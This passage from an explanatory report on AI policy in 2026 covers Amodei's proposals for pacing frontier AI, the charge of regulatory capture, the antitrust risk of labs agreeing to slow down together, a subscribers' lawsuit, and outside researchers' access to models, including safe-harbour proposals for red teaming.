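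### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the earlier plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles:

1. Labs must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test and audit them.
3. Evaluators must work inside the labs.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
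5. Government must have the power to block risky training.

Amodei rejects a general pause. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The phrase usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees, but here the charge is that leading labs want rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. In a conservative column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) says there was nothing to capture because big business created the rules. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

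Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives the best version of the worry. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place gains from rules that keep everyone in their current position, even if it sincerely believes in those rules.

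Several parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge well. Incumbents who want to control regulation usually ask for one weak national law that overrides stricter local ones and protects them from lawsuits. In passages that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes, Amodei instead asks that states stay free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law not protect a lab from liability. The proposed waiting period would also hurt the leading lab most, because a company far behind doesn't have a much stronger model to delay. Audits and inspectors fit the charge better, since they cost a small lab proportionally more.

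The plan would also bind Anthropic itself, whereas Anthropic's limits on frontier research with Claude Fable 5 apply only to customers. One critic has already taken those limits as evidence that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Each restriction of this kind seems likely to reduce support for the next safety proposal, even one that binds the company proposing it. Anthropic could reduce that suspicion by applying its limits on frontier research to itself or by letting an outside body decide who qualifies for an exception.

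Others think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating with China, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If so, the delay mostly shows good faith, which one lab can do without waiting for the others.

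### Why an agreement to slow down is legally risky

American antitrust law treats a company's own decision differently from an agreement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. Courts are hardest on competitors who agree to fix prices or limit what they produce, and a promise by rival labs to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit production.

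A safety motive is a weak antitrust defence for labs that agree to restrict competition. In 1978 a professional society that forbade its engineers to compete on price argued before the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and labs would have to argue something very similar.

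Antitrust law gives labs more freedom to cut off rivals individually than to agree on limits for themselves. Acting alone, Anthropic can refuse to sell Claude to a competitor for almost any reason, but if it and OpenAI agreed to hold back a dangerous model for three months, they could be sued. They could also be sued for jointly refusing to serve a third lab that had copied their models' answers, though each can cut that lab off on its own.

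In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined a range of proposals for cooperation under EU competition law. One was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Hua and Belfield found that such plans raise tensions with competition law, especially when the companies have market power, and argued that careful design could reduce them. EU law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition. A joint method for testing models would meet those conditions much more easily than a shared calendar of release dates.

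#### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the labs' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, and that this makes subscriptions worth less than they would be under competition.

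The plaintiffs cite the leaders' same-day replies to Amodei and a July statement in which employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

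Those concessions leave a narrow claim. Much of what the leaders said in public supported government action, and American courts require facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar statements. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something. Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't help them, because it was the kind of decision they accept. Their case would be much stronger if two labs set a joint limit without a law behind it. In early December the suit was less than three months old, too early for a ruling on the merits, but it may already be making labs' lawyers more cautious about talks.

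#### The debate over a waiver

In the September essay, Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and suggested that the US government mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover discussions about safety.

Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reported with approval Sacks's reply that labs don't need the government's permission to slow down. Altman also said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. A lab acting alone needs neither, but the racing model shows why acting alone may not work. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that raised its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6 would lose the race to a less careful team. Only an agreement that binds both teams lets the leader be safer than its lead alone would allow.

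A full antitrust exemption is risky because labs that may discuss safety in private can also discuss prices, release dates and which customers to refuse. In November 2026 most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The two federal antitrust agencies gave similar guidance in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking the law. A statement like that about AI incidents and test methods would probably cover most of what labs need to tell each other. It would not cover a joint slowdown, which would require Congress to pass a law.

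### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers provide much of the evidence that labs, regulators and the public need to trust any limit, but competition between labs restricts what these researchers can publish. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe, in general terms, what was missing.

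Anthropic's reason for withholding research methods is coherent. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up is dangerous too. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell how much of it serves safety. A government body that saw the full evidence could judge this without passing the evidence to rivals. For now, Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The paper also publishes three measurements: how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

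Researchers whom no lab has invited must work under ordinary customer terms. Those terms mainly target competitors, but some also restrict safety work. Under SpaceXSI's October terms, a university team that trained a small program to spot dangerous answers from Grok would need permission in its order form. This reading of the clause is an inference, and the company might never enforce it against a university. Hidden limits would have been worse, because if Anthropic had kept its original design for Claude Fable 5, an outside researcher measuring how much the model could speed up AI development might have measured a weakened version without knowing it.

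Platforms' terms create a similar problem for people who study AI in public use, such as bots that imitate human users or chatbots that spread false claims. X's terms set fixed damages for viewing posts in bulk, which could deter a university as well as a commercial scraper. The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to access data from very large platforms, but the United States has no equivalent. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the EU law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

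#### Proposals for a safe harbour

Red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, often breaks the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues asked AI labs for two commitments to protect researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a lab promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by having independent reviewers hear appeals.

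Researchers need protection from account closure as well as from lawsuits, since a promise not to sue is little use to someone whose account the lab has closed. The main objection to these protections is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Vetting by universities largely addresses this, though it may exclude skilled people who work alone. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook for a comparable safe harbour for journalists and researchers who collect public information from the site, so the idea could extend to platforms' data as well as to models.

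Rival labs are the hardest group to include in a safe harbour for safety testing. They have some of the best safety researchers and a strong motive to find each other's flaws, but they can use the tests to improve their own products. Anthropic accepted that risk when it made an exception for OpenAI's safety evaluations. A safe harbour could require competitors to send their results to the tested lab and then publish them, so that they couldn't pass off private product research as safety work.
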